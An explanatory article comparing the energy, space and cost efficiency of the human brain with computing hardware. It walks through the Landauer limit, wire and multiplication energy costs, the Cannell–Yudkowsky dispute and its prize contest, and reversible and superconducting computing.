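# Brain efficiency and intelligence per dollar: how computing hardware compares with the human brain

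## The claim that the brain is a benchmark, and the terms it needs

Brain efficiency is the amount of computation, or of useful intellectual work, that a brain gets out of the energy, space and time it uses. Most writing on it compares the brain with computing hardware. The human brain reads, plans, talks, learns trades and steers a body on about 20 watts (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, 2026). A watt is one joule per second, so the brain uses a little under half a kilowatt-hour a day. That is a large share of the body's energy. *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025) reports that the brain makes up 2% of body mass but uses roughly 20% of the body's energy at rest. It is still very little power by the standards of computers. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*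 (2023) appeared, draws 21 million watts, about a million times as much as the brain.

Estimates of the brain's power use vary slightly. The 2023 paper uses 12 watts, and *Brain Efficiency* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), the fullest case for the view that the brain is close to optimal, uses 10. Even a factor of two hardly matters here, because the disputes involve orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

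The brain became a benchmark because it proves that such a small budget is enough, though not that it is the smallest possible. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared using the brain this way to planning a bridge when only one bridge is known. Counting the bricks in the existing bridge might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith was writing about amounts of computation, but the point also applies to watts.

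### Neurons, synapses and operations

An operation is one elementary calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition. A FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in a form much like scientific notation. Computer speed is commonly measured in FLOP per second.

The brain's counterpart is harder to define. A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and the human brain has about 100 billion of them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes how neurons usually signal. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells. The neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions (charged atoms) through it. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical spike, the nerve impulse, runs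 down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end it reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of this effect is the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. According to Chiel and colleagues, a single neuron in the regions that handle learning, memory and decisions has potential inputs from about 10,000 others.

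An artificial neural network keeps the arithmetic of biological neurons and drops nearly everything else. Each artificial neuron multiplies every incoming number by a stored weight and adds the products to a running sum. Each multiplication and addition together is called a multiply-accumulate, which usually counts as two operations and makes up most of the work AI chips do. In *a silicon person*, the programmer geohot (2020) put the correspondence bluntly: "A neuron is an accumulator, and a synapse is a multiplier."

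If a neuron has three inputs with weights 0.5, 2 and −0.3, and a signal of 1 arrives on the first and third but nothing arrives on the second, the sum is 0.5 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. A chip that processes all three inputs performs three multiply-accumulates, or six operations, and one of the three multiplies by zero. In a brain, the second synapse receives no impulse and transmits nothing, so the same sum takes two synaptic operations. A synaptic operation is what one synapse does when one impulse reaches it. If each counts as one multiply-accumulate, the brain performs four operations for the same result. Cannell treats a synaptic operation as one multiplication or a small handful of operations, fewer than ten.

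The analogy is good enough to supply a unit, but it is open to challenge as a description of the brain. Chiel and colleagues object that a weighted sum leaves out some of the ways a single cell transforms information. They think the brain's efficiency in watts per FLOP may remain unknown until someone establishes a biological equivalent, which they call a "BioFlop". *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives a harsher warning that a FLOP rating for a nervous system may at worst be a mismeasurement. Carlsmith avoids the problem by asking how many FLOP per second would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method, which makes sense even if nothing in the brain resembles a FLOP.

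### Output divided by input

Efficiency is output divided by input, and anyone comparing efficiency has to choose both. If the output is operations, the input can be joules, cubic centimetres, seconds or dollars, and changing the input can reverse a ranking.

Carlsmith gives the speed and price of two machines of 2020. The V100, a graphics processor (GPU, a chip that performs many multiplications at once), manages about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost about $10,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, manages about 4 × 10^17 and cost about $1 billion. Suppose both get a job of 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Fugaku finishes in 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, while the V100 needs 46 days. If seconds are what counts, Fugaku is 4,000 times as efficient. If dollars of purchase price are what counts, the V100 wins by a factor of 25, since each dollar buys 10 billion FLOP per second against Fugaku's 400 million. (Fugaku's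 billion also paid for six years of technology development, which flatters the V100 somewhat.)

Whether brains or chips rank higher also depends on the measure. Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU performs about as many operations per second as a brain but draws about 300 watts, compared with the brain's 10, so the brain uses about one-thirtieth of the energy per operation. But the brain takes far longer to complete a single step, because neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second.

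The million-fold gap in power between the brain and Frontier does not by itself show a gap in efficiency, because efficiency depends on energy, which is power multiplied by time. *Variational Principle of Least Psychomotor Action* (2019) notes, in a comparison of human and robot workers, that a machine that wastes power can make up for it by working fast. A machine that draws a thousand times the power for a thousandth of the time uses the same energy.

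The choice of output matters just as much. A commenter on a later post, Cannell (2023), *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, said that birds may well travel further per calorie than jet planes, but jets have a higher top speed and carry more passengers. The same commenter asked why operations per joule should rank minds at all, when one could equally count the brain-size intelligences that an industry produces in a year. Joules, cubic centimetres and seconds can't be added together until they have prices, which is why the whole comparison is in dollars.

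### Six components and one relation

Intelligence per dollar is the useful cognitive work obtained for each dollar spent, with all costs included. It splits into two factors:

**intelligence per dollar = useful work per operation × operations per dollar**

The operations cancel, so the relation is true by arithmetic alone. It is useful because it separates how cheaply a machine calculates from how much its calculations accomplish, which are easy to confuse.

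For example, a V100 running at full speed for three years, or about 10^8 seconds, performs about 10^22 FLOP. At a price of $10,000, that is 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity and other running costs. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, so a dollar buys 100 million classified pictures. Halving either the chip's price or the number of operations per picture would double that number. The calculation must also include training, which took about 10^19 FLOP for ResNet-152, a billion times as many as classifying one picture. If the network classifies a billion pictures, training adds another 10^10 FLOP to each, and a dollar buys only 50 million.

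Cannell divides the efficiency of a learning machine into six components. The table below lists them in his units, and the last column shows where each one appears in the relation.

| Component | Unit | Factor it mainly enters |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | operations per joule | operations per dollar |
| Space | operations per square or cubic millimetre | operations per dollar |
| Speed | time or delay for key learned tasks | operations per dollar |
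| Circuits | size and number of steps for key low-level tasks | useful work per operation |
| Data | samples, observations or bits needed to reach a given level of circuit efficiency | useful work per operation |
| Software | suitability of learned algorithms to important tasks (no numerical unit) | useful work per operation |

Energy adds to the electricity bill, and space adds to the cost of silicon. Speed belongs with them because a faster machine at the same price performs more operations before it is replaced. A better circuit reaches the same answer in fewer steps, and better software chooses more useful steps. Data enters through training, as with ResNet-152, because a learner that needs fewer examples uses fewer operations to become useful. The two factors overlap somewhat. An answer can be worth more if it comes in time, so speed also belongs partly to the other factor, and data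 takes money to collect as well as operations to process.

Operations per dollar also has to count only the operations a machine actually performs. A chip's advertised speed is an upper bound on how many it performs per second. Carlsmith stresses that calculating units sit idle when a machine cannot store the information it needs or move it fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between memory and the circuits that calculate.

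Cannell's 2022 post leaves out software, by which he means what a mind has learned to do, such as the methods people use to find new physical theories or design algorithms. He sets it aside as something that culture and technology are still changing quickly. He also judges circuits on tasks that mattered in evolution, especially vision, and concedes that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. These limits are reasonable for a post about hardware, but they mean that his argument covers operations per dollar much better than useful work per operation. A large gain in either would raise intelligence per dollar in the same proportion.

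The relation also makes the choice of units matter less. Suppose one analyst counts a synaptic operation as one operation and another counts it as ten. The second credits the brain with ten times the operations per joule but a tenth of the useful work per operation, so both get the same product. A comparison of operations per joule alone changes tenfold depending on which count is used, and the best-known dispute about brain efficiency is over energy alone.

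### Half a million, or about ten

One of the two opposed claims is a passing remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written largely as imaginary dialogue, calls the brain's computation "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit" for its temperature. The usual starting point for such a limit is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. Yudkowsky's reason is that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite to be ready for the next impulse. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient and is more than 1.5 billion years old.

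Yudkowsky concludes that one could in principle build a general intelligence much more computationally efficient than a human brain. The half-million figure for energy is only part of his case, and his other arguments, which concern useful work per operation, don't depend on it. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a fast chip can do in sequence. A serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking its steps in turn, but a parallel machine can't in general imitate a serial one, so some tasks should take a brain far more operations than necessary. He also expects the brain's software to reach less than 1% of the theoretical maximum.

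Cannell holds that the brain is probably "at or within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so" of the energy limit for its size. He allows a gap of a few orders of magnitude if the machine can be smaller. His claim covers only irreversible computers, which erase information as they work and turn their signal energy into heat, as present chips and brains do. In his 2023 post, Cannell argues that Yudkowsky must have had the same class of machine in mind, because the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with an exotic reversible design. If so, the two disagree by a factor of about 50,000 on how far the brain is from the energy limit.

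Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cannell comes from their different views of what a synapse does. If an impulse at a synapse does work equivalent to erasing a few bits, then using thousands of ions is wasteful. Cannell replies that a synapse performs an analog multiply-accumulate, in which physical amounts such as electric charge represent the numbers, and that this needs orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch, even in an ideal device. He adds the energy used by the wiring, which he thinks Yudkowsky overlooked. His physical claims can be checked by calculation. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, have since made a bolder case that the brain is near its limit. They use a model of neural circuits to put its energy efficiency at 79% of the Landauer limit, though they call their estimate of that limit a rough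 reference.

Cannell thought the answer mattered because it would determine the headroom, the factor by which hardware could still improve after brain parity. Brain parity is the point where a machine equals the human brain on a stated measure, such as operations per joule. Six orders of magnitude of headroom would mean perhaps two more decades of progress at 2022 rates, or a much shorter period if AI systems sped up the work. If the brain were already near the limit, hardware could improve little more after parity.

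## Theory: the least energy a switch, a wire and a multiplication can use

### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit comes from a principle that Rolf Landauer of IBM stated in 1961. As Physics World puts it, any logically irreversible computation produces entropy. A computation is logically irreversible if its inputs can't be worked out from its output.

The minimum follows from counting. Suppose a memory cell holds a particle that sits in the left half of a box for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. Erasing the cell means putting the particle on the left, wherever it was before, so two possible starting states end as one. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, and two different states of the whole world can never merge. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere, and it survives in the surroundings, as a different arrangement of jostling atoms. The surroundings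 must now have at least twice as many possible arrangements as before. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so it rises by at least k ln 2. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that much takes heat:

**heat released per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2**

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 0.0259 electronvolts (eV) and the limit is 0.018 eV. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10^−19 joules.

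The derivation above counts arrangements because the usual summary, that the memory loses a bit of entropy and the environment has to gain it, leaves the word "entropy" unexplained, according to *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle*. The physicist David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy, in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), that the formula holds for two equally likely states and a single heat bath, and that other cases need other formulas. For example, a cell that holds a 0 nine times out of ten contains only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the minimum energy for resetting it falls to about 0.008 eV.

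Experiments support the principle. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reported the first measurement of the heat released by erasing a single bit. The physicists used a laser to create two adjacent wells, trapped a tiny bead in them, and tracked the bead as it moved between them. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites another test, a high-precision one from 2014.

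To apply the limit to a calculation, one counts the bits it erases. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023), a pseudonymous reply to Cannell, uses the example of adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit sum. This turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases at least eight bits, which takes at least 0.14 eV.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel points out that the nerves that carry a command to kick a leg use much more energy than the few bits in the command require. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell could accept all of this, because he argues that the limit, 0.018 eV per bit erased, is too low a minimum for a working machine, which also needs energy for reliability, wires and analog precision.

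### The cost of reliability

A bit keeps its value only if an energy barrier separates its two states. The chance that random thermal motion carries a particle over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At 0.02 eV, just above the Landauer limit, that chance is 0.46, so the device is barely more reliable than chance. At 0.1 eV it is 0.02, and at 1 eV it is about 2 × 10^−17. *Brain Efficiency* gives slightly different values for the first two, 0.49 and 0.01, but the differences don't affect the conclusion. Cannell therefore allows about 1 eV for each reliable switch and about 0.1 eV for one that makes frequent errors.

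Such tiny error rates matter because chips switch so often. Cannell imagines a 1-watt GPU built from the smallest possible transistors, each moving a single electron at 1 volt, and says it would make about two logic errors a month. At 1 eV per switch, this GPU would make 6 × 10^18 switches a second, and the formula above instead gives about a hundred errors a second. Getting down to two a month would take about 1.5 eV per switch, only 0.5 eV more, because each extra electronvolt cuts errors by a factor of more than 10^16.

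*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study of the standard technology for silicon chips, cites earlier estimates of the least energy an irreversible transistor switch can use. They run from 3 × 10^−20 to 6 × 10^−19 joules, or about 0.2 to 4 eV. Cannell's figure of 1 eV is within that range.

DaemonicSigil's first objection is that a bit's signal energy and the heat it must release are different quantities. The barrier has to be high while the bit is in use, but thermodynamics doesn't require the machine to dissipate the signal energy afterwards. A machine that recovers it needs to dissipate only kT ln 2 per erasure, however reliable the bit was. One of Cannell's sources, a paper by the engineer Michael Frank, makes this point in a later section than the one Cannell used. Once a bit is no longer needed, it doesn't have to be reliable,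 so the machine can lower the barrier gradually, let heat scramble the bit, and then push the particle slowly to one side. The main drawback is that this takes time.

Cannell replied that every conventional irreversible computer dissipates the whole signal energy, and that Frank's later section concerns hypothetical reversible machines. This is true of conventional chips, where a transistor empties its charge to ground and the energy becomes heat. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing energy-recovering circuits, explains why this is hard to avoid. A circuit can recover charge only by steering it out along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit first un-computes the state. A circuit that erases a bit without un-computing it therefore dissipates energy on the scale of the switch's signal energy, not Landauer's limit. So about 1 eV is a good minimum for the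 machines people build, but DaemonicSigil is right that thermodynamics doesn't impose it.

### The cost of wires

Chips and brains are both mostly wiring by volume, and Cannell thinks that wires use most of the energy in any densely packed computer. His model divides a wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at 1 eV. A bit travels as if each tile copied it from the tile before, and each copy uses one reliable-bit energy. A wire then uses between 0.1 and 1 eV per bit per nanometre, or about 10 to 100 femtojoules (1 fJ = 10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Measured values for wires on chips lie in that range.

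Cannell assumes that the brain has about 10^18 nanometres (a million kilometres) of axons and dendrites, carrying an average of 10 bits a second. At 10^−19 joules per bit per nanometre, this signalling would use 1 watt, or 0.1 watt with less reliable signals.

The same model shows why Cannell considers the location of a machine's memory so important. A GPU simulating a network the size of the brain might keep 10^15 bits of synaptic weights in memory chips 3 centimetres away. Reading all the weights once would use about 3,000 joules, so reading them a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which Cannell estimates reduces traffic by a factor of about 10,000.

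DaemonicSigil's second objection is that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had already made exceptions for light and superconducting wires, which carry signals with almost no energy loss. He considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections on a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times longer than an electron's, and superconductors too impractical. DaemonicSigil concedes the point about optics but sees no reason to dismiss superconductors, some of which work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. DaemonicSigil adds that an argument about what engineers will find practical shouldn't be presented as a thermodynamic one.

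The dispute over ordinary metal wires is more technical. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes (2023) agrees that optics and superconductors are unlikely to cut a chip's total wire losses by orders of magnitude, but he denies that Cannell's figure is a physical limit even for metal wires.

Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, compares the voltages that a transistor and a wire need. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch cleanly, or 20 times kT divided by the charge of an electron. A wire's signal only has to be well above the electrical noise. The noise voltage is √(kT × bandwidth × impedance), and 20 times that is about 0.7 millivolts for a chip running at 3 gigahertz. Chips use 500 millivolts for both because that is easy. The energy for charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage 700 times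 too high uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy as necessary.

Byrnes also objects to the tile model itself. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long is raised over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises together, because signals travel through it at a good fraction of the speed of light. Landauer's argument requires that two neighbouring tiles could have different values, so that four possible combinations (00, 01, 10, 11) are reduced to two (00, 11). In this wire, neighbouring tiles always have the same value, so there is no such reduction. Cannell replied, as Byrnes quotes him, that a wire picks up noise at the Landauer scale at each nanoscale step. Byrnes wanted to see that derived from the standard formulas for electrical noise, and the two never agreed on a common starting point.

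Cannell's best evidence is that his tile model predicts the losses of real chips, which Byrnes calls a coincidence. Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of on-chip wire, its capacity to hold charge, at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Charging a millimetre of such wire to 1 volt takes ½CV², or about 100 femtojoules, which matches Cannell's upper figure. At 0.1 volts the formula gives 1 femtojoule, but the tile model gives 10 because its energy falls only in proportion to the voltage. At Byrnes's 0.7 millivolts, the formula gives about 0.3 eV for a millimetre, less than the tile model gives for a few nanometres. The two models agree near the voltages that chips happen to use but differ at other voltages, so agreement with present chips is weak evidence for the tile model.

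Byrnes describes two ways to use lower voltages. One keeps normal transistors and puts a tiny step-up converter in front of each, perhaps a stack of piezoelectric blocks that turns a small voltage into a strain and the strain into a larger voltage. A group at IBM worked on this and seems to have given up. The other replaces the transistor with something that switches at about a millivolt, such as a microscopic mechanical contact carrying many electrons' worth of charge. The US National Science Foundation gave $50 million over ten years to a research centre for low-voltage switching. Some of the approaches have worked in laboratory demonstrations, but Byrnes is "not particularly holding my breath" for commercial chips.

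### What the prize contest settled

Much of this argument took place in a contest. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, offered money for serious technical reviews of Cannell's post. He said he couldn't assess the physics and would not judge who was right. He would reward entries that moved the debate forward.

More than a hundred comments followed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) names four winners: DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, a commenter called spxtr, and Ege Erdil, who wrote the CMOS paper with two others. Each received $150, part of it from Cannell.

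The most useful entry was spxtr's calculation for a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long, which followed Erdil's suggestion to look for a real cable that beats Cannell's bound. If 1 watt of signal enters the cable at 5 gigahertz, about nine-tenths of it turns to heat along the way. The remaining signal is still far enough above the thermal noise that the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The heat comes to about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as the minimum for dissipative wires. The calculation assumes perfect coding and leaves out the electronics at each end, but it is enough to show that an ordinary metal conductor can fall below the supposed limit.

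Cannell's position can account for coaxial cables because they are far thicker than wires on a chip. In a summary he wrote for the contest, he says the brain is near the "pareto frontier" for practical 10-watt computers. On such a frontier, a design can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another, so a wire could use less energy if it were thicker or slower. Nothing in the contest refuted this version of his position, but it is an engineering judgment about trade-offs and is not proved by any formula involving kT.

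Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but by the end of the contest he was "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He says his opinion is a layman's, and the contest produced no other verdict.

### The cost of a multiplication

Cannell's third addition is the energy that a synapse needs for an analog multiplication. The charged particles that carry the signal arrive at random. If N particles take part, their count fluctuates by about √N, so the signal has only about √N distinguishable levels. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels and needs 256², or about 65,000, particles, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. The precision in bits is about ½ log₂ N, so each additional bit quadruples the number of particles and the energy.

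At a noisy 0.1 eV per carrier, an 8-bit multiplication uses about 6,500 eV, or 10^−15 joules. Cannell estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^15 synaptic operations a second, which would need 0.1 to 1 watt at that rate. Including the wires, his theoretical minimum is 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he allots to the brain, so he puts the gap at roughly an order of magnitude.

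This calculation is also Cannell's answer to Yudkowsky's point about the thousands of ions pumped for each impulse. Under the contest announcement, Yudkowsky raised the point again and added the 10,000 or so neurotransmitter molecules that carry each impulse across a synapse. Cannell replied that precision in an analog device takes many carriers, but Yudkowsky said this didn't explain the 10,000-fold redundancy.

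That explanation holds if the synapse has to be both analog and precise, but the need for precision is doubtful. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, but he also cites measurements of real synapses that average around 5 bits. Five bits need only about 1,000 carriers, 1/64 of the number for 8 bits. He acknowledges that the typical synapse's minimum energy may be orders of magnitude lower than his figure, but argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy because energy rises steeply with precision.

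As for the first condition, DaemonicSigil points out that physics doesn't require analog multiplication. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers erases at most the 16 input bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that uses under 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain somehow needs the noise of analog signals, that also lowers the energy needed, since a device gains energy by absorbing random bits from its surroundings. Cannell dismissed the 0.32 eV figure because it ignores how multipliers work and what their wiring needs.

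By a rough estimate, a conventional digital 8-bit multiplier uses about 1,300 eV per multiplication, a fifth of the analog figure but 4,000 times DaemonicSigil's. Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in a minimal 4-bit multiplier, with a tenth of them switching in each operation, and assume that the number grows with the square of the precision. An 8-bit version then has 1,200 transistors and about 120 switches per multiplication. The estimate uses Cannell's figure of 1 eV for each switch and for each of the ten minimal wire segments he allows per switch. Control circuits could multiply the total by ten. Cannell's claim that analog and digital designs use about the same energy near 8 bits holds up reasonably well for machines that do not recover their signal energy.

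All of DaemonicSigil's objections succeed against the claim that the brain is near a thermodynamic limit, and Cannell eventually agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". That narrower claim is partly right. The estimate of the energy needed for reliable switching holds for present kinds of switch, and the estimate for analog multiplication holds if 8 bits is the right precision. The estimate for wires describes present designs, and much lower energies remain unexplored.

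The calculation also explains much of the gap between "half a million" and "about ten". Cannell's minimum for one synaptic multiplication, 6,500 eV, is about 360,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. Counting a synaptic event as roughly one erased bit therefore puts the brain hundreds of thousands of times above the limit, even if the brain uses only Cannell's minimum energy.

### How far silicon is from its own limit

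Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU uses about 100 watts for switching that single-electron transistors could do with 1 watt, so each switch moves a few hundred electrons. He thinks the practical room for improvement is closer to 10-fold than 100-fold, because even ideal transistors would need wires between them.

Ho and colleagues treat the uncertainty more carefully. They consider 4-bit operations, because low precision uses the least energy and some neural networks tolerate it. They allow 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per transistor switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The second range is wide because much of a real chip does something other than arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic,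 that is still about ten times as many transistors as the bare multiplier needs.

If only switching used energy, chips could perform between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule, with a midpoint of 1.9 × 10^16. Including wires and leaking current lowers the combined estimate to 4.7 × 10^15, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. The capacitance of wires per centimetre has hardly changed in one or two decades, and better insulating materials could reduce it by a factor of four at most. The estimate assumes that chips keep discarding their signal energy, so it does not cover reversible designs.

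Two hundred is a little more than Cannell's upper figure, but the two estimates don't really conflict, because the switching range alone covers more than three orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

Shrinking transistors now accounts for only part of that pace. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that IBM had shown the first chip technology below 1 nanometre, with stacked transistors and up to 70% better energy efficiency than the company's 2-nanometre chip of 2021. Doubling every 2.7 years would have given a 3.6-fold gain over those five years, while IBM's gain was at most 1.7-fold. IBM expects the technology to reach the market in as little as five years.

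### Reversible and superconducting computers in 2026

A reversible computer avoids the limits in Cannell's argument by not erasing its intermediate results. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the idea from Landauer to Charles Bennett, who in 1973 began studying how algorithms could save energy by making more of their steps reversible. The computer keeps what it would normally discard, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory. This takes extra time, extra memory or both, and theorists have studied the tradeoffs for decades.

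In silicon, the usual method is adiabatic switching, which means charging each wire gradually instead of connecting it straight to a fixed voltage. If the resistance is R, the capacitance C and the charging time t, the loss is about (RC/t) × CV². Charging over ten times RC loses a fifth as much energy as the ordinary method, and doubling the time halves the loss again. *RENESIS* therefore describes the trade of speed for energy as roughly one for one. Extra lines, leftover outputs and the un-computing itself add overhead, and the software works out for each circuit whether the recovered energy is worth it. According to *RENESIS*, the best use is in repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. A chip that runs ten times slower to use a tenth of the energy per operation does a tenth as much work for its purchase price.

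*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) recounts that JASON, a group that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic in 1984, and that the defence research agency DARPA later paid for a test chip. About a dozen programmes have since made adiabatic test chips in CMOS. A reversible chip draws about as much power as the ordinary chip it replaces, but saves energy because a special power supply recovers most of it for reuse. If that supply recovers 90%, the wall socket still has to provide the other 10%, however good the logic is.

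Reversible computing was already a larger field in 2023 than Cannell suggested in describing it as more or less one researcher and some graduate students. It now includes at least one company, the US start-up Vaire Computing. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) reports that Vaire has built a promising component but still needs to build further demonstrators.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to Landauer's limit, at very low temperatures. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that dissipated 24 kT per junction, the basic switching element. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports a memory bit stored in a single whirlpool of superconducting current. Flipping the bit uses an estimated five times the limit.

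The memory bit works at −269 °C, about 4 kelvin, where kT is some seventy times smaller than at room temperature. Cooling cancels that advantage, because even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin, and real ones need several times more. Including the energy for ideal cooling, the bit would use about 0.09 eV per flip and the adder about 0.6 eV per junction, compared with Cannell's 1 eV for a reliable room-temperature switch. Amir notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

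## Theory: size, heat and speed

Reversible and superconducting designs save energy by changing how switches and wires work. Shrinking the whole machine is a simpler way to save energy, since a signal that travels half as far along the same kind of wire uses half the energy. Wiring also matters more in larger machines because, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out, a computer's connections have to grow faster than its number of processors. But a smaller machine has less surface to lose heat through, and a faster one produces more heat.

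### How small a brain could be

Cannell estimates the brain's minimum size by adding up the volumes of its essential parts. An 8-bit synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers, and he assumes it also needs about that many molecules, each around a cubic nanometre. If a tenth of the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses are that large, they occupy 2 cubic millimetres. The 10^18 nanometres of axons and dendrites occupy another cubic millimetre if they are one nanometre thick. A real brain fills about 1,000 cubic centimetres, or a million cubic millimetres, so its volume is about 300,000 times the minimum and its radius about 70 times.

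*Brain Efficiency* concludes that the brain's radius is at most about 100 times the minimum necessary, and more likely 10 times. That minimum leaves out everything cells need to stay alive and cool, and long wires have to be thick to carry signals quickly.

Whether synapses need 8-bit precision matters less here than it did for energy. At 5 bits the synapses would need 1/64 of the volume, but the wires would still fill a cubic millimetre, so the factor of 70 would rise only to about 100. Wire thickness matters much more. Wires 30 nanometres thick would fill 900 cubic millimetres and reduce the factor to 10.

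### The cooling dispute

Shrinking a brain reduces the energy used by its wires but not by its synapses, because a multiplication takes the same energy however close the synapses are. A machine at the upper end of Cannell's theoretical minimum uses 1 watt for wires and 1 watt for synapses. At a tenth of the radius, the wires use 0.1 watts and the synapses still use 1 watt. Total power falls from 2 watts to 1.1, but the surface area shrinks to a hundredth, so each square centimetre has to pass 55 times as much heat.

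To show how serious this is, Cannell spreads the brain's 10 watts over 0.01 square metres. That gives 1,000 watts per square metre (W/m²), about as strong as sunlight on the ground. He then uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law for a black body, an ideal radiator of heat:

**power radiated per square metre = σT⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10^−8**

At this power density, an object that could lose heat only by radiating it into empty space would settle at a little under 100 °C. If a brain with a tenth of the radius gave off the same 10 watts, its power density would be 100 times higher and its absolute temperature about 3.2 times higher. Cannell gives 1,180 kelvin for that case and 3,750 kelvin for a hundredth of the radius.

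The area in this calculation is too small. A sphere of 1,000 cubic centimetres has a surface of about 0.048 square metres, which lowers the power density to about 200 W/m². The same formula then gives a temperature of −27 °C, so even if its other assumptions hold, the calculation doesn't show that an uncooled brain of normal size would overheat.

Commenters on the post raised the more basic objection that neither brains nor chips lose much heat by radiation. Brains conduct heat into blood, and chips conduct it into a metal heatsink and then into moving air or liquid. The fluid can carry the heat to a much larger surface elsewhere, so the size of the computer's own surface need not determine its temperature. Cannell himself describes the human body working this way, with blood taking heat from the brain and sweat evaporating from the entire skin. He replied that the formula only indicates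 how hot a device would get without active cooling. He later added that the link between size and temperature was not one of his core claims.

In that exchange, a critic replaced the black-body formula with the law of conduction, under which the heat crossing each unit of surface is proportional to the temperature difference divided by the distance the heat travels. If wires use all the energy, halving each of the machine's dimensions halves its power and quarters its surface, so twice as much heat crosses each unit of surface. But the heat also travels half as far, so the temperature difference stays the same and the machine can shrink without getting hotter. The critic was not confident that this last step would hold in practice.

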